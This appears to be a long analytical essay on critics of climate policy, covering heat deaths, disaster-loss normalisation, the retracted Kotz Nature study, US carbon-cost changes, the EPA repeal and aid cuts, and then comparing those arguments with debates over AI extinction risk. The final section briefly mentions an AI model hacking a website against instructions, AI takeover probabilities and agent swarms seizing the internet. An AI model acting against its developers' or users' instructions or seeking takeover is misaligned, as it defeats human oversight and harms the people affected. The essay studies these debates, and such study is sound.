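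The Lancet Countdown's figure for heat deaths is 63% higher than in the 1990s. The world's population grew by about 30% over that time, so the increase per person is roughly a quarter, and ageing explains part of it. Lomborg also argues that warming prevents more deaths from cold than it causes from heat, saving 166,000 lives a year. Science Feedback's *Global warming contributes to increased heat-related mortality* calls the claim unsupported. Deaths from cold belong in the calculation, but a net saving so far wouldn't show what would happen at 3°C of warming.

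### Disaster losses as a share of wealth

Disasters destroy more property than they used to, largely because there is more property to destroy. Lomborg (2025) therefore measures damage as a percentage of GDP and says that it has declined since 1990. Pielke has long made a more detailed adjustment for American hurricanes, known as normalisation. It estimates what an old storm would cost today:

normalised loss = original loss × inflation × growth in wealth per person × growth in local population

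A hurricane that did $1 billion of damage when prices were a fifth of today's, people were half as wealthy and the coast had a third as many residents would do $30 billion of damage now. After adjusting past losses this way, Pielke and his colleagues found no clear long-term increase in hurricane losses. Other researchers have adjusted the figures differently and found that the most destructive storms have become more common.

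Raw loss totals need some adjustment, and it is a mistake to use them as evidence of worsening weather. But adjusted losses still reflect both the hazard and the quality of protection. If storms become 20% more destructive while better buildings reduce the share of property lost by 40%, losses as a percentage of GDP fall by 28%, because 1.2 × 0.6 is 0.72. That figure leaves out the cost of the stronger buildings.

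Property damage is also heavily concentrated in a few events, so thirty-five years of data can't show much about the worst storms. Meteorological records are better for finding out whether hazards are changing, because they don't depend on what people have built.

### The retracted *Nature* study

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), estimated that climate change would reduce incomes by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without it. That came to $38 trillion a year by 2049. They estimated from data on regions within countries how temperature and rainfall affect growth, then projected the effects forward. Their estimate for 2100 was a 62% loss of world output, about three times similar earlier estimates.

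The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, soon used the paper to update its damage estimates, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

In August 2025 three other researchers, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, showed that the data for Uzbekistan contained anomalies, and that removing this one country brought the result close to earlier estimates. A single faulty series can have a large effect because averages are sensitive to extreme values. If 99 regions each lose 1% and an error makes the hundredth appear to lose 100%, the average loss nearly doubles.

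A week later Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, published a different criticism. Kotz's team had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. Ten regions that share one economic shock provide closer to one observation than ten, so the true uncertainty is larger. When Schötz corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

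The authors broadly accepted the criticisms and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the corrections were too extensive for an erratum. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that their revised estimate of the income loss is 17% instead of 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. They had changed the data and the method, and outside reviewers had not yet approved the new version. Schötz said it still did not account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

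Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complained that *Nature* took more than 18 months to act after first learning of the flaws. That is a long time for a paper that central banks were using. But its authors published their data, thanked their critics and withdrew the paper, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to mislead.

Removing Uzbekistan alone brought the estimate much closer to earlier work, so the revised figure of 17% must depend partly on the new method. The small change from 19% is therefore less reassuring than it looks, and the 17% figure deserves little weight until other economists have tested that method.

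PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) maintains that damage up to mid-century outweighs the cost of cutting emissions. Even if true, this isn't a cost-benefit test, because a policy deserves credit only for the damage it prevents, and the "commitment" in the retracted study's title refers to losses that past emissions have already made largely unavoidable. Ridley made the same mistake in the opposite direction when he used the total benefit of past warming to argue against cutting future emissions.

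### Other high estimates

Like Kotz's team, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig found very large losses. In a 2024 working paper, they estimated that 1°C of global warming reduces world output by 12%, while in DICE the step from 1°C to 2°C reduces it by about 1%. They used global temperature rather than each country's own weather, and found that global temperature better predicts damaging extremes such as storms and heatwaves.

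That is a sensible reason to use global temperature, but it gives them only one temperature per year for about sixty years. An oil shock or financial crisis that follows a warm year can distort the result, and they can't correct for this by comparing countries, because every country has the same global temperature in a given year. Global temperature also usually stays within a tenth or two of a degree of its trend, so they have to extrapolate a long way to estimate the effect of a permanent one-degree rise.

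Timothy Neal's team's projection of a 40% loss for 2100 has a similar weakness, and it also uses SSP5-8.5, the scenario that Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider implausible. People who quote the 40% as the likely loss under current policies are therefore relying on an unsettled method and a scenario that assumes far too much coal use.

Losses could still be much higher than the low estimates. When a result isn't statistically significant, the data can't rule out zero, but they also can't rule out something much worse. If the range around a 17% loss extends down to zero and is roughly symmetrical, it also extends up to about 34%. That range includes Lomborg's figure of 3.6% by the end of the century, but also losses nearly ten times as large.

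## 2001 to 2026: did the critics weaken support for climate policy?

Politicians have quoted the critics' arguments for decades, but that alone doesn't show the arguments changed any decisions, because governments that already oppose climate policy tend to look for economists who agree with them. Experiments are better evidence than speeches of whether the arguments affect public opinion.

### Cost studies in the Kyoto debate

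Some of the critics' ideas reached Washington long before Lomborg was known. In 1983 Thomas Schelling and William Nordhaus both suggested in *Changing Climate*, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences, that adapting to warming would probably be cheaper than preventing it. Franta (2021) writes in *Weaponizing economics* that neither gave a detailed analysis to support this, and that the Reagan administration used the report to promote coal.

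From 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry, paid the consulting firm Charles River Associates for a series of cost estimates. In the first, the economist David Montgomery calculated that cutting emissions by 20% would require a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national income by 1.7% by 2020. He also claimed, with little evidence, that avoiding warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100.

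The firm's later models put no money value on avoided warming. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists who ran them, told Franta that they "couldn't actually weigh the costs and the benefits". Any policy looks like a loss when only its costs are counted. William Cline's optimal carbon tax, for example, would go from a gain of $143 trillion to a loss of $128 trillion.

In 1997 Senator Chuck Hagel cited one of these studies, without mentioning who had paid for it, when he introduced a resolution against the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, citing its cost. Donald Trump used figures from a new study by Montgomery, Bernstein and others when he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

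Politicians clearly used industry-funded economics. Franta also argues that it played a key role in defeating one climate policy after another, which is harder to establish. The Senate passed Hagel's resolution 95 to 0, and the resolution objected to the lack of limits on developing countries as well as to the cost. It would almost certainly have passed without the study. Franta's claim is more plausible for John McCain and Joseph Lieberman's 2003 emissions-trading bill, which lost 55 to 43. Opponents relied heavily on the firm's forecast of lost jobs, and seven senators could have reversed the result by switching sides.

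Lomborg can't have had much influence on Bush's decision, because Bush announced it in March 2001, several months before *The Skeptical Environmentalist* came out in English. The consultants' studies also differed from Lomborg's work, because he compares costs with benefits, even if he gets some of them wrong.

### The Australian centre

Tony Abbott's government in Australia abolished the carbon tax in 2014 and the following year offered about A$4 million for a Lomborg research centre at the University of Western Australia. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate sceptics, reports in its profile *Copenhagen Consensus Center* that the university withdrew after a backlash, the education department invited other universities to talk to Lomborg, and the government cancelled the offer in October 2015. Abbott's party had replaced him as prime minister a month earlier.

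Abbott abolished the tax before he tried to fund Lomborg's centre, so the centre can't have caused the repeal. In Denmark, as in Australia, Lomborg's support depended on who was in power. A centre-right government gave him an institute in 2002, and its centre-left successor ended his public funding a decade later. According to DeSmog, he lost about 90% of an annual budget of £1.5 million.

### How the United States cut the social cost of carbon

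In 2017, the Trump administration made a more technical change that affected regulations. It changed how federal agencies estimate the social cost of carbon, which they use to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. According to GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, agencies kept the same economic models but counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7% instead of 2.5%, 3% and 5%.

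At a 3% discount rate, the value for a tonne emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7. Since GAO used the same rate for both figures, leaving out foreign damage explains essentially all of that drop. The 7% rate reduced the value further, to about $1. A loss 50 years away is worth almost seven times as much today at 3% as at 7%.

Suppose a rule cuts emissions at a cost of $20 a tonne, and each tonne does $50 of damage worldwide, $7 of it in the United States. The rule produces a gain of $30 a tonne, but an agency that counts only the American damage calculates a loss of $13 and rejects it. If every country reasons this way, they all reject cuts that would leave them better off together. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, criticised the domestic method for ignoring this reciprocity and how damage abroad spills over into the United States. It also objected to the 7% discount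 rate because the models express damage as lost consumption, while 7% is supposed to reflect the return on private capital.

Other governments made very different choices. Canada kept the older American method and used a value of $38 for 2020. Germany used $218 for 2016, partly because it gives more weight to poor people's losses.

The high discount rate resembles what Robert Mendelsohn and other critics of Cline had wanted. But leaving out damage to other countries contradicts Schelling and Lomborg's concern for poor countries, because an official who values losses in Bangladesh at zero can't consistently argue that money for climate policy would do more good there.

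According to S&P Global (2020), agencies used the lower values to help justify weaker rules for power plants, methane leaks and vehicles. The lower values made these decisions easier to defend but probably didn't cause them. Trump had promised during his campaign to scrap the power plant rule, and the March 2017 order that withdrew the old estimates also told agencies to review the power plant and methane rules. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage and by 2023 was using about $190 a tonne. Trump reversed course again in 2025.

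### Chris Wright and the Energy Department report

Chris Wright, who ran a fracking company before Trump made him Energy Secretary in 2025, has stated the critics' position more fully than any other senior official. He accepts that people are warming the planet, calls the warming a by-product of progress, and considers lack of energy in poor countries a greater threat. Matt Ridley and Lomborg have made similar arguments for years.

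Wright recruited five authors known for doubting mainstream conclusions: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. Their July 2025 report concluded that warming probably did less economic harm than people commonly believed, that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good, and that the direct effect of American policy on the climate would be too small to detect.

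More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. In September the National Academies concluded in a separate assessment that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had strengthened since 2009. Some of the five's points were reasonable, including their criticism of the RCP8.5 scenario, but a group chosen for its shared doubts was unlikely to produce a balanced assessment.

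According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court also ruled on 30 January 2026 that the group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, public records and a fair balance of views.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had cited the report in August 2025, when it proposed to repeal its endangerment finding. In that finding, the agency concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limits on emissions from new vehicles. The agency announced the final repeal on 12 February 2026 and published it six days later.

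Pillion (2026), in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*, notes that the final rule explicitly excluded the DOE report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says EPA had first proposed new scientific findings as an alternative reason for the repeal, then declined to make them. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) instead gives two grounds. The main one is that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise vehicle standards aimed at global climate change, which, if correct, makes the size of the danger legally irrelevant.

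The timing also suggests that the report made little difference. Trump ordered a review of the finding on his first day in office, and the head of the EPA recommended reconsidering it in February 2025, five months before the report appeared.

EPA's second ground is much closer to the critics' arguments. The agency calls the vehicle standards "futile" because they can have no material effect on the global climate. Lomborg argued similarly when he calculated that the Paris pledges would reduce warming by 0.05°C. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports EPA's estimate that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055. By Lomborg's rule of thumb, that would cause less than 0.004°C of warming.

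The cost of even such a small amount of extra warming can be large, because it affects the whole world for a very long time. EPA estimated the repeal's other effects, mainly cheaper vehicles and higher spending on fuel, at between a net loss of $180 billion and a net gain of $920 billion. It put no money value on the damage from climate change or on the health effects of dirtier air. The next table subtracts climate damage at three values, assuming for simplicity that every tonne does the same damage in today's money.

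| Social cost of carbon | Damage from 8.3 billion tonnes | Net result of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in EPA's analysis | none | −$180 billion to +$920 billion |
| $7 | $58 billion | −$238 billion to +$862 billion |
| $50 | $415 billion | −$595 billion to +$505 billion |
| $200 | $1,660 billion | −$1,840 billion to −$740 billion |

Even on EPA's most favourable estimate, the repeal's costs exceed its benefits if a tonne of emissions does more than about $111 of damage. In two of its four scenarios, EPA ignored fuel costs after the first two and a half years, which partly explains its range of estimates. The $1.3 trillion in savings that EPA advertised is only the gross saving on vehicles.

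The futility argument could also be used to dismiss all the world's emissions by dividing them into small enough parts. American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, more than any country except China, the United States itself, Russia and India. If 4% is too little to regulate, so is each of the 25 parts of that size that make up the world's emissions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* adds the legal objection that courts had repeatedly upheld a finding of danger without any test of how well the resulting rules would work.

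States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. If judges accept the main legal ground for the repeal, later administrations would be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under the Act, so that ground could matter more than any economic argument.

### Bill Gates and the Antalya summit

In October 2025 Bill Gates published *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, a memo to delegates at that year's climate summit. He wrote that warming was a serious problem but wouldn't end civilisation, that human welfare was a better measure of progress than temperature, and that health and prosperity were poor countries' best defence. He also complained that a "doomsday outlook" was diverting resources from the most effective ways to help people in a warmer world.

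Schelling had said much the same in 1992. Trump claimed that Gates had admitted to being wrong about climate change, but Gates rejected this as a misreading. He still wanted emissions to reach zero, and still invested heavily in clean technology. There is also no good evidence that the critics converted him, since his foundation had always spent far more on health than on climate. But with the memo, Gates became the most influential supporter so far of their argument about priorities, and he couldn't easily be called a climate sceptic.

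The collapse of the November 2026 summit in Antalya is weaker evidence of their influence. *Lomborg jubler over klima-kollaps* (Hartung, 2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., quotes Lomborg calling the collapse "a fantastic thing for the world". He argued that nobody can negotiate a deal in which every country agrees to harm itself, and repeated his call for green energy research.

But the countries that rejected the deal mostly wanted a stronger one. Ireland's climate minister said the European Union would not endorse a text that did not mention fossil fuels, according to *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo. The Marshall Islands, Panama, Vanuatu and Belize objected too. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had opposed naming fossil fuels. Developing countries also complained that the draft had no credible plan to pay for adaptation, according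 to Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit*. Since a single country can block a decision, the summit's failure can't show that governments have accepted Lomborg's priorities, though it fits his long-standing prediction that they would struggle to agree on costly cuts.

### What experiments show about cost arguments

Researchers test whether an argument changes opinion by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing their views with those of people who haven't seen it. Few experiments have tested a careful cost-benefit argument like Lomborg's, so most of the evidence is indirect.

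Tobia Spampatti and colleagues ran one of the largest related experiments, with 6,816 people in 12 countries. They showed participants real examples of disinformation about climate science and policy. Belief in climate change fell by 0.16 of a standard deviation, and positive feelings about climate action fell by 0.33. If opinions follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.33 moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 37th percentile. Short messages meant to protect people beforehand, such as by stressing the scientific consensus, had almost no effect.

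That is a substantial change from a few minutes of reading, and it suggests that attacks on climate policy can work even when people's beliefs about the science hardly change. However, 0.33 should not be treated as the effect of reading Lomborg. The experiment mixed claims about policy with outright denial, the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and in ordinary life people also hear replies.

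*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, is closer to his argument. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, they asked participants about a carbon tax. Some could also choose a nudge, such as enrolling households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Offering the nudge, which was cheap but would do much less than the tax, reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve.

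Lomborg offers research as a cheaper alternative to rapid emission cuts, so his readers could well respond in the same way. But research is a far more valuable policy than a nudge, and someone who drops a bad climate policy for a better one hasn't been misled. The risk is that people reject the tax and then nobody funds the research.

Telling people about costs and benefits can also raise support. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them short videos. Explaining how a carbon tax and other policies work, and who gains from them, increased support much more than explaining the effects of climate change. The best predictors of support were people's beliefs about a policy's effectiveness, its burden on the poor and its cost to their own household. These are largely what the critics write about, so their claims could plausibly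 influence opinion even among people who are worried about warming.

### Do warnings of doom backfire?

Lomborg explains the recent loss of interest in climate policy differently. In February 2026 he argued that voters had grown tired of constant alarmism and that exaggerated fear had caused a political backlash.

*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, is the study people cite most often for this. They gave 97 students a news article on global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is fair became more sceptical after reading the frightening version. A second experiment, with 45 people, found a similar pattern. Results from samples this small are unreliable, and the effect applied only to some readers.

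Much stronger evidence comes from a 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, who tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Frightening information made people about 12% more willing to share climate content on social media, a larger increase than any other message produced. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. Asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6%.

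Doom messages attract attention without adding much support for policy, and they may discourage some people from acting. That is a fair criticism of campaigners who rely on them, but it doesn't show that alarmism caused the political retreat since 2022. Experiments that test a single message can't measure the weariness that might come from hearing warnings for twenty years, so Lomborg could still be partly right, but nobody has shown that he is.

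### Energy prices, inflation and party loyalty

The critics' persuasiveness can't by itself explain the timing of the retreat. Lomborg has made much the same case since 1998, but concern about climate change rose in many rich countries during the late 2010s and fell only after 2022.

Inflation and energy prices match the timing better. Prices jumped after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Antalya summit took place during another surge, after war between the United States and Iran. Earlier downturns had a similar effect. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".

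Party loyalty is probably even more important in the United States. Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 78% of Democrats considered climate change a major threat to the country, up from 58% about a decade earlier. The figure for Republicans, 23%, had barely changed. Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and concluded that statements by political leaders and the state of the economy affected public concern most, while scientific information had little effect.

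The critics may still have had some influence alongside these causes. Politicians who want to oppose climate policy need arguments, and an argument about cost is more convincing to a family whose heating bill has just doubled. The critics may also have kept Republican concern from rising as Democratic concern did. Surveys can't rule that out, because nobody knows what Republicans would have thought without the critics.

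Support for a policy is also easily confused with the importance people give it. Lomborg points to less media coverage, politicians who prefer to talk about the cost of living, and strategists who advise them to avoid the words "climate change". These show that the subject has become less prominent. When Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, mostly in 2021 and 2022, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. Their answers didn't commit them to giving anything, and opinion has cooled since in some countries. But many voters still favour climate policy while caring more about other issues.

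### Did the money go to health and nutrition?

The opportunity-cost argument assumes that governments would move money from climate policy to uses such as vaccines and food for malnourished children, but they have a mostly poor record of doing this.

Lomborg argues, with some justification, that rich countries met their promises of climate finance for poor ones largely by relabelling aid that could have fought hunger and disease. The charity CARE reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Its strictest standard counts only money beyond the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income. By that standard, 7% of the climate finance that rich countries reported from 2011 to 2020 was new. By a looser standard, about half was.

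That is substantial displacement, although some of this money paid for irrigation or flood defences, which Schelling would have called development. By the OECD's count, rich countries met their promise of $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late, so Lomborg is wrong that they have continuously failed to provide it.

If climate spending takes money from aid, cutting climate spending ought to help aid recover. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001 and two years later announced a $15 billion programme against AIDS, the top priority of Lomborg's first panel. But rejecting Kyoto didn't free that money in the federal budget, because the treaty's costs would have fallen mainly on companies and consumers. In 2005 John Quiggin pointed out that the Danish government that hired Lomborg had repeatedly cut foreign aid.

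The cuts of 2025 were a much larger test. The Trump administration left the Paris Agreement again, ended most American climate finance and closed the US Agency for International Development. Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and France, Germany and the Netherlands also cut theirs. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, international aid for health fell by 21% in one year, to about $39 billion. American health aid fell by two thirds.

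A study in *The Lancet* projected that the American cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection assumes that aid caused the past falls in mortality and that nobody will replace the missing money, so the true number may be much lower. Governments were cutting the kind of programme that had come first in the Copenhagen rankings.

John Quiggin accused Lomborg of attacking Kyoto loudly while staying silent when governments neglected his supposed priorities. That is too harsh a judgement of his whole career. In *Best Things First* (2023), Lomborg proposed twelve health, education and farming policies that would cost $35 billion and, by his estimate, save 4.2 million lives a year. But in his February 2026 article, he celebrated the retreat from climate policy and regretted the aid lost to climate finance without mentioning the far larger cuts that governments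 had just made to aid itself.

In July 2025 Congress repealed or restricted many of the tax credits for clean energy, saving roughly $500 billion over ten years. That would have covered Lomborg's list of twelve policies, which would have cost $350 billion over the same period. Congress instead put the savings towards a package of tax cuts that still added more than $3 trillion to the federal deficit.

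## 2023 to 2026: the same arguments made about AI risk

Some veterans of the climate dispute have joined the one about AI. In late 2026 two long-standing critics of environmental doom published *p(Doom) Is Stupid* in Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank that looks to technology and economic growth to solve environmental problems. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. The two writers admit they have no special knowledge of AI, but claim that years of arguing about climate change and nuclear power taught them to separate real risks from prophecies of disaster.

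The Breakthrough Institute's position on climate resembles Lomborg's. Its *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* relies partly on the fact that deaths per person from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of 25 or more over roughly a century. As with Lomborg's version of this argument, the decline is real but weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

### Catastrophe, misuse and known remedies

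The Breakthrough writers accept that AI is dangerous, because governments and criminals can do terrible damage with it and software can cause harm without a mind of its own. But they object to the attention people pay to human extinction.

One of their examples is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which looked for ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everyone, though those warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The two writers reply, sensibly, that nobody should judge AI safety by a standard under which such a war doesn't count. But this is a reason to worry about more outcomes, and it doesn't show that any of them is less likely.

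Lomborg made a similar complaint about people who expect global warming to end mankind. He could add that mainstream climate economics doesn't predict this. Critics of AI warnings can't say the same about AI specialists. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", though he added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

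The Breakthrough writers also think people worry too much about misalignment and too little about misuse. They call misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. People do use the word loosely, but it is easy enough to define. Misaligned AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user, without anyone meaning harm. By that definition, hacking the website is misalignment, and requesting the bioweapon is misuse.

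Their most optimistic claim is that the necessary remedies are more readily available, and less sweeping, than either side supposes. Some people who expect catastrophe partly agree. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who once thought that preventing misalignment would take a deep new insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove most of the problem. Yet he also puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%. These views are compatible because a known remedy helps only if companies and governments use it, as with carbon taxes, which economists have known about for decades.

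### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and people must then change how they work. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

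Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it will suddenly outpace people's ability to control it. Their position resembles the lukewarmers' argument that climate feedbacks are weak.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants even more. The reviewer thinks AI could overtake human intelligence soon enough to deserve serious attention now, but doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. A superhuman system would still have to run slow experiments to learn how living things behave. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments, and its opponents could ask other AI systems for advice.

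The comparison with climate is loose here. Physicists can calculate the warming without feedbacks by hand and check the feedbacks against satellite data and past climates, but there is no comparable way to measure how much power extra intelligence brings.

On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their open release. They argue that a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters are a better defence against fraud than training the model to refuse. Similarly, controls on buying dangerous biological materials work whether or not a terrorist has used a chatbot.

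The climate counterpart of resilience is adaptation. Building a sea wall doesn't make the sea rise faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that one of their resilience measures, promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Ramez Naam, a technologist who also wants wide access to AI, says in the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider if he believed a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. So the case for open models depends on whether AI could pose such a risk, which is the question that divides the two sides. Most of the resilience list avoids this problem, since measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help whichever side is right.

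Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from Lomborg in rejecting cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in autumn 2026, they argue that forecasters have no past cases to count, unlike car insurers, and no reliable theory to calculate from, unlike astronomers tracking asteroids. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A larger group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at 0.38%. The two groups answered different questions, but that can hardly explain an eightyfold gap.

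Weitzman faced the same difficulty and concluded that economists should pay more attention to extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such numbers. That principle is reasonable, but a risk that nobody can estimate may still be large. Treating it as small is the mistake Ridley made about climate feedbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this mistake by asking for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

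### What they have said since

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute. Downes, a Canadian writer on education who disagrees with them, quotes them as objecting that extraordinary measures tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government. The objection to acting on anticipated harm would also have counted against limiting greenhouse gases in 1992. It is weakest when the harm would be hard to reverse.

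By autumn, Narayanan and Kapoor were conceding a good deal. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they described extinction warnings as sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety, but agreed that governments drastically underinvest in protection against catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, most of which governments never carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor even thought it worth studying one of the year's most alarming warnings, that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet.

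Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the opportunity-cost argument than the climate critics usually did, because they don't assume that attention taken from one danger will go to one that deserves it more.

### Replies from people who fear catastrophe

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable, and argues that AI has spread faster in nearly every way. He gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI doing half of them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such comparisons leave out how little many people use AI and how much more expensive computers were.

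*AI is not normal technology* instead objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's logic, arguing that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. But it accepts that their policies may be right.

Alexander also replied to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system depends on observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, AI will at some point surpass people. He accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at every stage since 2019. His letter is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to stop, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent system could do without slow experiments.

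Other replies are about how likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As its title suggests, it argues that the worse the possible outcome, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* takes the opposing view. It makes the objection Jim Manzi had made to Weitzman, that once extinction is in the calculation, almost any cost of preventing it looks acceptable.

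The Newswire article offers the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942 the project's scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the physics and found that it couldn't. The example helps sceptics less than it seems to, because those scientists had a theory that could settle the question before they tested the bomb, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about AI forecasts is that no such theory exists for AI.

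### Do warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

People with different politics say extinction talk is a distraction. The Breakthrough writers think it diverts attention from misuse. Harford lists nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among the dangers people forget while they worry about AI. Researchers in AI ethics, such as Timnit Gebru, are more concerned about biased software, surveillance and exploited workers. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, complained that the British government's AI Safety Summit ignored systems that had wrongly denied people benefits or asylum. Many of these critics want companies to face more scrutiny, so they are a poor match for the lukewarmers.

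Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

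Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how it affected their ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

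Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that three or four would look significant by luck alone, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 is significant, and it contradicts the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 supports the claim but narrowly misses significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In that study, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

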